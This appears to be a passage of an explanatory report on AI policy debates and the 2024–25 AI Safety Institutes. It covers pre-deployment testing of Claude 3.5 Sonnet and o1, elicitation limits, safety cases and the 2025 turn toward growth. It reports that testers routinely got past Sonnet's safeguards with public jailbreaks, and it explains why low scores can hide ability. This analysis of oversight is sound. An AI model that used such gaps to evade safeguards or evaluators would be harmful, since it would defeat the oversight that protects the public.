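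The number of lives saved per day is also likely to be small in a model's first weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people take a long time to turn a new AI method into products and longer to reorganize their work around them. Factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings. If hospitals and clinical trials limit how quickly a model helps patients, a patient gains little from getting it two weeks sooner. *American Dynamism*, published by Andreessen's firm a16z, reports his view in a summary of a June 2026 conversation that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional.

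Cybersecurity is the main exception, because defenders can use a new model on the day of its release. This makes the accelerationist case against Sol's thirteen days much stronger for cybersecurity than it would be for medicine.

### Learning by using

A second argument is that nobody can design good safety measures for a technology before people use it. One reader in the exchange on Roots of Progress wrote that engineers can improve safety controls as AI develops, and that a society waiting for guaranteed alignment "will never proceed".

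There is good evidence that testing before release misses problems. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Part of the trouble was that one of its inputs recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that was available in testing but would be missing when a prediction was most useful. The developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and it behaved bizarrely in long ones. Regulators also learn from problems that appear in use. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new curbs on trading.

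Trial and error works only if mistakes are survivable, as all of these were. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a case in which that condition nearly failed. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll that was expected to yield 6 megatons but yielded 15. The fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The physicists learned from the test, but it harmed people who had no say in it.

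Jason Crawford looks for a position between complacent optimists and fatalistic pessimists in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, an essay published by Roots of Progress, which he founded. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy argues that the two sides would first have to settle how much harm a mistake could do. Developers can go ahead and keep an eye on safety if a few mistakes would have mild consequences, but not if the field is full of hidden traps and one mistake could doom humanity.

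Nuclear power suggests that engineers can sometimes prepare for an accident they have never seen. Crawford gives containment structures part of the credit for the absence of casualties at Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Engineers had built the containment beforehand because they could identify the failure they feared. But he condemns the approval process for giving regulators no incentive to weigh costs against benefits.

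Learning by use is a good policy for most AI products, but not for AI that could help someone make a pandemic virus. For cases in between, developers can release a product in phases and learn from a small group of users before a mistake can reach everyone, as OpenAI argued when it released Sol in stages.

### A rival will build it anyway

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen writes that the "single greatest risk" of AI is that China wins the contest for dominance in it. He accuses the Chinese Communist Party of planning to spread its AI around the world through 5G networks, foreign loans and consumer apps. If China will build dangerous models whatever the West does, restraint seems to give away the lead without improving safety. American officials took up this argument in 2025.

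Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He does not dispute that the two countries are competing, but identifies three assumptions that would have to be true for dropping safety rules to help one of them win.

The argument works only if the lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024 and China's was $9.3 billion. Abiri thinks leads shrink because researchers publish their methods, change jobs and copy released models, and because computing gets cheaper.

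Abiri's figures are less conclusive than they look. Some of the gaps he cites closed on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the top models were running out of room to improve. He is right that rivals quickly catch up with any given model, but a country can still stay ahead if it always has the newer one. In late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind the strongest American ones.

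The argument also requires safety rules to cause enough delay to matter. Abiri replies that China regulates too, and that its security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE by about six months. He also cites Britain's financial regulator, whose "sandbox" for testing new products under supervision cut the average time to authorization by 40%. Some of his other evidence is weaker. A survey in which investors asked for clear rules was about digital assets, and IBM's figures on faster data clearance describe its own program. Abiri admits that badly designed rules do slow companies down. His evidence shows that regulators can write rules that cause little delay, but not that they usually do.

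Finally, the accelerationist case requires that being first makes a country safer by more than the lack of safeguards makes it less safe. Abiri thinks the net effect is to make it less safe. If capabilities spread within months, a country that rushes out a model without safeguards soon faces the same abilities in the hands of hackers and, later, of people trying to make biological weapons. When both countries drop their rules, neither gains a lasting lead and both are more exposed, which Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

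A supporter of the race can answer that American restraint does not produce Chinese restraint, and Abiri himself describes both governments as avoiding binding limits. This is a serious argument against a long pause, but a much weaker one against testing before release. Even if the lead were only three months, a thirteen-day wait would use up about a seventh of it, and the company could keep training its next model in the meantime. Holding back a model may also be worthwhile even when a rival will soon have the same ability, because software companies can use the time to repair the flaws the model would exploit.

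### Rules that concentrate power

Andreessen borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers benefited because it closed the legal bars. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out startups and open-source rivals. He argues that the bootleggers win, and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew much larger.

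Fortune (2023) quotes him saying on a podcast that big companies want "a government-protected cartel" in which an AI business needs "fleets of lawyers". In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord make the related argument that top-down control fails when the people at the top become corrupt, because nothing below can correct them.

People outside the movement confirm much of this. According to Abiri, Dodd-Frank raised the banking sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Altman's support for licensing is also consistent with this account. Helen Toner sat on the OpenAI board that fired Altman in 2023 and knows the AI safety community well. In *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she writes that people in that community long assumed fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, would be better, and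 that for months they treated licensing as the obvious policy. In August 2023 she co-organized two workshops on how licensing might work, and participants concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time.

The fear about state power has also gained support since 2023. If officials did approve each of Sol's early users by name, companies that wanted access depended on their favor.

But a rule can be good even if some of its supporters are greedy. Andreessen accepts this and says he must also answer the arguments on their merits. His own firm also stands to profit from light rules. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one link it gives as evidence that people are paid to "attack AI". The link led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

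Even without safety rules, only a few firms could build the largest models, because the data centers cost billions of dollars. Lawmakers can also write rules that apply only to the largest developers, as Biden's reporting rule did. So the argument is strong against requiring every developer to hold a license, but much weaker against requiring the biggest firms to test their models and publish the results. Publishing the results probably weakens those firms' position, because outsiders learn things that only insiders knew.

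### Defensive acceleration, dynamism and normal technology

Some writers agree with accelerationists about concentrated power and with the safety side about the dangers. A single example makes it easiest to compare three of their positions. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can write a full-chain browser exploit without help, which Sol failed to do in OpenAI's tests. A safety-first official would hold the model back until safeguards reliably stopped attackers from using it, while an accelerationist would release it.

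**Defensive acceleration.** Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration (d/acc). Toner describes it as building technologies that help people manage the problems other technologies cause. Its supporters want to speed up selectively. Faced with the browser exploit, they would run the model against Chrome and Firefox first, repair what it found, and fund software that is harder to break. Google has done something similar on a small scale by adding language models to its "fuzzing" tools, which feed programs unusual inputs to expose bugs.

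A tool that finds a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Defensive acceleration therefore works only if defenders get the model first, which requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. For models that find exploits, the result is close to the list of trusted partners that the US government and OpenAI drew up for Sol. Buterin's approach works best for technologies that have little use in an attack, such as better ventilation against airborne disease.

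**Dynamism.** Toner takes the terms dynamism and stasis from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Dynamism is "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", while stasis is a planned world that values stability and control. Toner thinks this contrast describes the quarrel over AI better than the charge of safetyism does, because many people who worry about AI are enthusiastic about technology and comfortable with risky bets. She argues that critics are really reacting to proposals that put someone in charge of everything. Her extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which imagines an invention so destructive that only worldwide, real-time surveillance could protect civilization from it.

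Toner also argues, against accelerationists, that a future in which AI systems or a handful of people make all the decisions would not be dynamic either, however fast its economy grew. She therefore wants to prevent catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but adds that "if we handle them by massively concentrating power, we haven't succeeded".

Postrel's test is whether rules let people act on their own knowledge, make commitments that others can enforce, and criticize and compete with one another. Toner uses this test to support transparency, whistleblower protection, independent auditors and open models. She makes a narrow exception for "some precautionary friction" before a developer releases the weights of a frontier model. In the exploit case, she would presumably want the developer to publish what it had found, let auditors check it, and delay any open release while others prepared.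 She would oppose a permanent board deciding who may build such models. Toner says she doesn't have solutions, and her principles don't specify how much friction is enough or who should impose it.

**Normal technology.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was, over decades and under human control. They doubt that a developer can make a model reliably refuse misuse, because harm depends on context the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a criminal trying to steal passwords. They would put the main defenses where attacks arrive, for example in email filters, browser protections and programs for finding software flaws.

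They call their overall strategy resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning measures that restrict powerful AI to a few actors, such as licenses to build models and bans on open weights. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and they expect enforcement to become more draconian as training gets cheaper. If everyone relies on a few models, a single flaw also endangers everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

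They would give the exploit-writing model to as many defenders as possible and not rely on keeping it from attackers. Restrictions, they argue, would deprive defenders of the model while determined attackers trained their own. But they expect automated flaw-finding to favor defenders, and would reconsider if the balance changed. That condition matters because a browser maker can send a repair to most users within days, while a hospital running old software may take years to install one, and an attacker needs only one vulnerable target. The American officials who held back Sol evidently did not trust that the balance favored defenders.

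Narayanan and Kapoor differ from accelerationists on most other questions. They reject the idea of a trade-off between regulation and the spread of AI, want strong rules for risky uses of AI, and suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They think that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophe.

The three positions differ more if the model can guide a novice in making a virus, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. Defensive accelerationists would need vaccines and early-warning systems that take years to build, and until then they would have to accept a delay or take the risk. Toner's friction would have to last longer. Narayanan and Kapoor would still restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment rather than to the model, because information about bioweapons is already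 online. That is reasonable if the model adds little to what a search engine provides. If it adds a lot, controls on materials and equipment become the only barrier left, and the case for holding back the model is much stronger.

### Where the poles agree

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both treat it as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Extreme accelerationists and people who fear extinction share this view. The e/acc writers Beff Jezos and bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to leave biology behind in order to spread to the stars. Yudkowsky expects something similar but wants to prevent it.

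Andreessen is harder to classify because he shares the pessimists' view of how large the change will be but rejects their fear that AI will have aims of its own. He predicts an "intelligence takeoff" in the manifesto, but he also insists that AI is a machine owned and controlled by people, no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

Both poles also argue from the threat of disaster. "Only innovation-accelerating bubbles can prevent the apocalypse," Hobart and Huber write, in a line quoted in Blockworks' *Book review*. In his endorsement on the cover material of *Boom*, Andreessen calls too little progress humanity's greatest risk, ahead of climate change and misaligned superintelligence. When the alternative is ruin, almost any measure looks acceptable, including a worldwide pause or the release of an untested model. Less extreme members of the two camps have more in common. In Collier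 and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Clara Collier observes that effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, and the progress movement both treat technology as the main force shaping human life and care about how to direct it.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Evidence could settle several of these disagreements. Researchers can measure how long a lead lasts, how quickly companies repair flaws that a model finds, and whether novices do better laboratory work with a model than without one. Narayanan and Kapoor think evidence could even settle the disagreement about the danger of a catastrophically misaligned AI. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid would hit was already determined, and further measurement resolved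 the question. They hope that research on AI systems will do the same. The comparison is imperfect because developers keep building new kinds of AI while researchers study the old ones.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. When Andreessen calls delay a form of murder, he equates letting someone die by withholding a cure with killing them, and many people think killing is worse. If AI successors could replace humanity and flourish, Beff Jezos might welcome it, but nearly everyone else in this debate would not. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise the question of legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this principle, more than self-interest, led many scholars to oppose California's AI safety bill in 2024.

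Deciding who bears the burden of proof involves both facts and values. A 2023 Crooked Timber post replying to Andreessen doubts the apocalyptic scenarios but finds no convincing argument that they can't happen, so it leans towards precaution. The economist Noah Smith responds to that kind of reasoning in Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety*. He writes that people can imagine unforeseen catastrophes from many technologies, including video games, and that a species that let such fears stop it from inventing anything would probably be making a mistake. Both writers are uncertain about the danger, but they disagree about who should have to prove their case before a company goes ahead.

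## 2024: what the first AI safety institutes did

In 2023 AI companies held almost all the evidence that could settle such arguments. They tested their own models, and nobody outside could check the results. The UK government cited this in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) as a reason to set up a public testing body.

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million to spend, and on November 2, the last day of the Bletchley summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers promised to repeat its 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as it still needed the money. It had two dozen researchers by February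 2024, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). By May it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests (UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*).

The United States announced its own institute in the same week, to carry out duties that Biden's executive order had given the Commerce Department. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Its budget was much smaller than that of the British institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) put it at $10 million for 2024 and 2025, with around a dozen staff. Paul Christiano, who pioneered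 the training of models on human feedback, joined the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, known for his work on supervising AI systems by having them debate each other, joined the British one.

Other governments set up similar bodies within months. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven governments with such a body, including France, which gave innovation more weight than safety. South Korea was not yet on their list, but it had co-hosted the second AI summit in May and promised to help build a network of institutes.

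| Body | Money | Work it did or planned |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million to start with | Tests and research |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024 and 2025 | Tests and standards |
| Japan AI Safety Institute, part of an agency under the economy ministry | Unclear | Surveys, study of test methods, standards |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, an existing body with a new role | $37 million in 2022 | Research |
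| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Tests |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | Regulation, codes of practice and tests |

Only the EU AI Office had a law to enforce, and the EU was still phasing in that law's duties for companies that make general-purpose models. The other bodies could ask, test and advise.

### Research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues treat the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluations are central to all three.

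The British institute did the most research. It built Inspect, a toolkit for testing language models, and released it for free in April 2024. The US institute then used Inspect in its hacking tests. Japan chose not to do research and development and planned to draw on other institutes' results.

Standards let others repeat a method of testing. In July 2024 the American institute published draft guidelines on how companies should set risk thresholds and protect their models from theft. Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that such guidelines are voluntary but can become binding if lawmakers refer to them. She thinks the institutes are suited to standards work because they combine technical staff with the standing of a government. International standards committees usually revise a standard only every five years, which is too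 slow for AI.

The institutes worked with governments, companies and scientists. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models. The British institute also coordinated an international scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio. The report gave governments a shared account of the evidence but did not recommend policies.

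The British government founded its institute to examine misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Harm to society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which critics of the Bletchley summit had accused governments of neglecting. But the tests that the institute published in May 2024 covered only hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous action, and safeguards. One likely reason it left out harm to society is that it tested models in isolation, while discrimination depends heavily on how an employer or a welfare office uses them.

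### How a pre-deployment test works

The institutes need a company's permission to test its models before release. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the British institute this access, according to *Safety first?*, an essay by the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI also signed agreements with the American institute.

The testers then choose the risk areas. For an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, they chose biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. They included software development because a model that cannot hack might still help someone build a model that can.

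Question sets are the easiest tests to run. In their joint report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a biology test of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as how to fix a failed experiment or what a stretch of DNA does. They avoided textbook questions because models already scored about as well as experts on many of those, so they would have learned little from a higher score.

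Agent tasks test what a model can do over many steps. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has done so far. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it on an isolated virtual computer and adds the result to the record for the next round. Most of the hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. A computer can grade these automatically by checking the string the model submits.

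Experts also work with the model directly. When Sonnet failed a hacking task, British testers gave it hints or corrected its course to find out how much human help it needed to succeed. Other experts red-teamed the model with jailbreaks.

The staff tried to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They first ran the tests on a separate practice set, read the records for signs that a bad prompt or broken tool was holding the model back, and fixed any problems before the full run. They also gave the model several attempts. It passed a hacking task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, since a real attacker can usually tell when an attack has failed and try again.

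The institutes ran the same tests on new models and on models that were already public, because a new model that is no better than the public ones adds little danger. Where they could, they also compared the new models with people. PhD-level biologists had answered the biology questions, and each challenge in the American hacking test had a record of how long the first human team took to solve it.

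Finally, the institutes reported to the company before it released the model, and to the public afterwards. They published their report on Sonnet four weeks after its release, and their report on OpenAI's o1 thirteen days after.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In the table below, the comparison score is the highest score by any other model in the same test. The scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and the institutes' two technical reports.

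| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
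| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model was far ahead of those already on the market. Sonnet could do most of what a software engineer without security training might manage, but it failed most of the tasks meant for someone with one to three years in the field. In the American test of Sonnet, no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. In the British test, no model solved any of the three tasks at the level of an experienced practitioner or above. Sonnet found two of the three flaws in one of the hard tasks, but could not exploit the third even with hints.

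In biology, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts at planning gene-cloning work, fixing laboratory protocols and reading figures. It matched them at reading tables and did slightly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only with the help of software tools. These results are weak evidence about biological weapons, because the American testers did not ask about weapons. The British institute did not publish its biology results. That may have been prudent, but it left the public with multiple-choice scores as the only official evidence on one of the dangers governments feared most.

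The safeguards did worst. When American testers used publicly known jailbreaks, Sonnet in most cases gave answers it should have refused. British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. Anthropic knew these findings before it released the model. The weak safeguards mattered less than they would today, because the abilities they protected were modest and NIST noted that companies have other ways to prevent misuse.

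The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied for testing often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers, so the institutes had to build workarounds. It still solved every American hacking challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency read the records of its attempts. The institutes did not test o1's safeguards, and their version lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one.

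The scores are also less precise than they look. The British institute tested the same version of Sonnet in both rounds, and the model's apprentice-level score rose from 36% in November to 46% in December because it solved five of 14 tasks in the first round and six of 13 in the second. A law that banned models scoring above 40% would have allowed Sonnet in November and banned it in December. The December report also gives two apprentice-level scores for o1, 46% in a summary and 36% in the detailed results. NIST's own summary uses the lower one.

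In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that nobody should read the results as a sign that any system "is safe or appropriate for release". They had written almost the same about Sonnet. They called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned that their comparisons could not reliably rank models, partly because they had tuned their testing software to the Claude models in the first round. UK AISI added that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had. OpenAI's own safety report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentions the institutes' tests but omits the results.

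### Why a failed test proves little

When a model breaks into a practice network, the main doubt is whether it worked out the solution or had seen it during training. To check this, the British institute wrote 32 of its 47 hacking tasks privately. Sonnet scored slightly lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, possibly because it had seen some of the public ones, but the gap was too small to change the overall findings.

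Failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a poor prompt, a faulty tool or too few attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain system on each try. The chance that ten tries all fail is about 90% (0.99^10), so the testers will probably record a zero. An attacker who lets the model try 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

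The number of steps a model is allowed also affects its score. In the American hacking test, cutting Sonnet's limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its score by less than a percentage point, so a longer test would probably have added little. But o1 kept solving new challenges as its limit rose, after the other models had largely stopped improving. Testers who set the limit based on Sonnet's results would have underestimated o1. In 2026 the British institute confirmed the problem, finding that raising the limits on computing power changes how capable an agent appears (UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*).

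The institutes also spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, so a determined user could afford far more attempts. The depth of access also matters. The British institute tested an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred from Anthropic's published description that the testers had only shallow access. The post warned that users with more time and better techniques might later draw out dangerous abilities that such testers had missed.

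This qualifies Karnofsky's view that a question test is better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. A low score is reassuring only if the testers have good reason to think they got the model's best performance.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In August 2024 the British institute announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control. In November it published a template for arguing that a system lacks dangerous hacking abilities, which is a type of "inability" argument.

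An argument of this kind breaks one large claim into smaller ones that people can check separately. Suppose a developer claims that its model would not let an unskilled person break into company networks. It might argue as follows:

1. Anyone who breaks into such a network needs certain skills, for example finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving from one machine to another.
2. The test tasks cover all these skills and are easier than a real attack.
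3. The testers drew out the model's best performance, with good tools and many attempts.
4. The model failed the tasks.
5. Nobody will soon be able to add tools or training that would change the result.

If all five steps hold, the model probably lacks the ability. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can say which step they reject. The 2024 joint tests would not have supported such a case, because the second and third steps would both have failed. The British institute tested Sonnet in only six of the nine areas of hacking skill it had listed, leaving out tricking people into giving up access, writing malicious code and knowledge of critical infrastructure. It also tried only one agent design.

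Safety cases also require the developer to show that a model is not dangerous, whereas after an ordinary test officials must show that it is. This helps regulators, but a developer that writes its own case has an incentive to overlook weak steps in it. An inability argument also stops working once a model starts to pass the tasks. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold, and the jailbreak results for Sonnet show how difficult that would have been in 2024.

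### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in a network, though some did not yet have one. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members wanted their technical work to be compatible, so that a company would not face different tests in every country.

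The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 (US Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute*). According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), members agreed to share research findings, domestic test results, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools, but only "as appropriate".

Those two words matter because members had unequal access to the strongest models. The American and British institutes got early access to models from companies in their own countries, while most other members had no such companies. Thurnherr recommends that the two institutes share their standards, testing software and lessons about running an institute with the other members, but hold back test results until after a model's release. A leak could help a competitor or a hostile state, and companies might stop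 cooperating. This is sensible advice for the two institutes, but the other members would not learn that a model was dangerous until the public could already use it.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but stayed outside the network, preferring to cooperate through the United Nations. The Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of research organizations, had only weak links to the Chinese government. Fort describes a trade-off in setting standards. The Seoul group has the expertise and can move quickly, but rules it writes alone will have little legitimacy elsewhere. A worldwide body would have that legitimacy but would be slow. She suggests working with both, and adding a separate track for the United States and China on matters such as accident response. The San Francisco network took the faster approach. It has since dropped "safety" from its name, as several of its members have.

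### What the institutes could not do

The institutes depended on companies that could refuse to cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that some companies were not giving the British institute the access they had promised. The institute denied this. Thurnherr notes that an institute without legal powers may not even know what information to request.

The institutes had no power to block a release. The UK government stated at the outset that the British institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. If testers had found something alarming in Sonnet, they could have told Anthropic and their ministers, but Anthropic would still have decided what to do.

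Both joint reports also describe "a limited period" of access, during which staff had to adapt their software to an unfamiliar model, run the tests, check the records and write up the results. When testing Sonnet, they were still correcting bugs in the tasks after the full run. They wrote that users would probably find better ways to get results from the model, and more ways around its safeguards.

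The institutes also needed the companies' goodwill. The British government planned to borrow staff from industry. An institute that published a harsh report might get less access to the next model, and outsiders could not tell whether that risk had softened a report's wording. Araujo and colleagues also report the worry that voluntary testing might make lawmakers less willing to pass binding rules.

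### The case for a voluntary design

Supporters had good reasons to begin this way, the most practical being speed. The British institute was testing unreleased models by February 2024, three months after its launch, while the EU's law, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, was not yet fully in force at the end of 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presents the institutes as an answer to the "Collingridge dilemma", the problem that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do. A testing body lets a government learn early without committing to rules it may regret.

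The strongest argument against making the institutes regulators is that the science was not ready. A regulator needs a test that gives the same answer twice, and in late 2024 nobody had one for hacking, let alone for biological weapons. Sonnet's apprentice score fluctuated, and if officials had used such tests to grant or refuse permission, companies would have challenged every refusal in court, probably with success. If the institutes did not have to defend a verdict, they could publish their mistakes and improve their methods.

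Companies also share more with people who cannot punish them. An engineer answering a regulator has a reason to consult a lawyer before explaining a model's weak points. Araujo and colleagues therefore suggest that the institutes leave regulation to other agencies and advise those agencies. They think having no regulatory powers kept the institutes small, expert and out of political fights. They concede that a single agency with both experts and legal powers might write better rules, as the EU was trying to do.

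Testing does not have to stay voluntary. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* sets out a case for binding rules on the makers of the most capable models, to be introduced later with the institute's experts helping to shape them. Araujo and colleagues think the prospect of stricter enforcement was one reason companies opened their models to the institutes. If so, voluntary access works only while companies believe a law might follow, and it weakens when a government promises not to pass one.

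In the 2024 tests, neither institute reported an ability that would have given Anthropic or OpenAI a strong reason to hold back its model, so nobody learned how a company would respond to a bad result it was free to ignore.

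## 2025: from safety to security and growth

Companies had opened their models to the institutes partly because they expected stricter rules to follow. In the United States that expectation faded in January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, ending companies' duty to report their safety tests. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order, which contains nothing about testing models, gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and told them to suspend or rescind anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that policy.

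European leaders also began to talk less about danger and more about growth. They had changed their minds mainly about how much they would lose by being cautious, and they had no evidence that the dangers were smaller. Britain's technology secretary instead described "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025).

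### Competition with China and pressure for growth

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower training cost. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, called the release a wake-up call for America and warned that autocratic governments would fill the gap if regulation weakened Western companies. Andreessen had made much the same argument in 2023, and now the White House was making it. In the introduction to their AI plan, reprinted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), officials described a race for global dominance and compared it to the space race.

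In Britain the pressure came more from a weak economy. The government published a plan for AI-led growth in January and presented safety work as a way to support that growth. Kyle wrote that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities "unless we mitigate its potential risks". In 2023, the Conservative government had already predicted that the institute's work would "pave the way for increased adoption". American officials more often described safety rules as an obstacle to growth, which helps explain why the two countries rewrote their institutes' mandates differently.

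### The Paris summit and Vance's speech

France hosted the third AI summit on February 10 and 11, 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people. More than 1,000 came to Paris, and France announced over €109 billion in investment commitments, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Safety had almost disappeared from the official documents and was discussed mainly at side events. Many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul had written them, but none presented one in Paris. President Macron described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children, but he did not list safety or fundamental rights, which had been central to EU policy since 2020.

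Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson said it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, also urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

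Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Like Andreessen, he suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. He also told Europeans that partnership with authoritarian governments, which subsidize cheap technology for export, would let those governments into their information systems.

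Vance's examples of bad policy had little to do with the institutes' work. He criticized the EU's Digital Services Act for policing misinformation and its privacy law for burdening small firms, and he mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He named no test for hacking or biological weapons, and no rule that had delayed a frontier model. He also promised to protect American AI from "theft and misuse". Near the end he conceded that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", as quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025). The speech made "safety" an awkward word for any government that wanted good relations with the United States, but it left room for testing under another name.

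### What the renamed institutes dropped and kept

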